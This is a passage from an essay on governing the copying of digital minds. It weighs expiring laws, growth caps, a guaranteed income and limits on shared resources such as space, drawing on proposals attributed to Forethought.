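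However, the resource owners would have far more reason to lobby the officials than any single mind would. With 100 million minds, adding another 1% would raise the owners' income by $5 billion a year and cost each existing mind about $50.

Forethought recommends that major new laws expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Forethought cites as a success Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

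Expiry is riskier for a limit on copying, because if legislators fail to agree, the limit lapses and they may never be able to restore it. A safer clause would let the population grow slowly, say by 1% a year, until legislators agreed. Forethought also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years. This would be a mistake for a limit on copying, since anyone who wanted the limit gone could end it sooner by running more machines.

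A guaranteed income with no limit on numbers would need much less policing, but free copying would soon bankrupt it. In the worked example, promising every mind $2,000 a year would use up the economy's output at ten billion minds. A population of 100 million that doubled every month would reach that number in less than seven months. The guarantee could last if it covered only a fixed list of people, or if each new mind arrived with an endowment. But a fixed list would leave new minds without a guaranteed income, and the price of an endowment would itself limit how many minds people made.

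The narrowest option is to let people make as many copies as their own resources allow, and to set limits only where people share something, such as an electorate, a public budget or unclaimed resources in space. Forethought suggests that countries might need multilateral approval to claim resources in space, perhaps starting when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such limits would not stop wages from falling or protect minds from cruel owners.

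| Option | What happens if one country refuses to take part |
|---|---|
| Fixed principle, adjustable rate | It fails if that country can sell its minds' work abroad or claim new resources |
| Temporary pause | It survives if the pause is short. In five years of yearly doubling, one mind in a thousand becomes about 3% of the total |
| Guaranteed income for all, no limit on numbers | It fails even if every country takes part |
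| Limits on shared resources only | It survives if the others can keep that country from taking more than its share |

Elections and public budgets are easy to protect from a foreign country that copies digital minds freely. Space is much harder to protect, because one country with good rockets could take most of what is within reach. An agreement about space would therefore have to include every country capable of settling there, or its members would need enough power to stop those that stayed out. Forethought says that governments do not discuss the question seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. That could make an agreement easier, since countries may be more willing to give up resources that none of them expects to reach soon.
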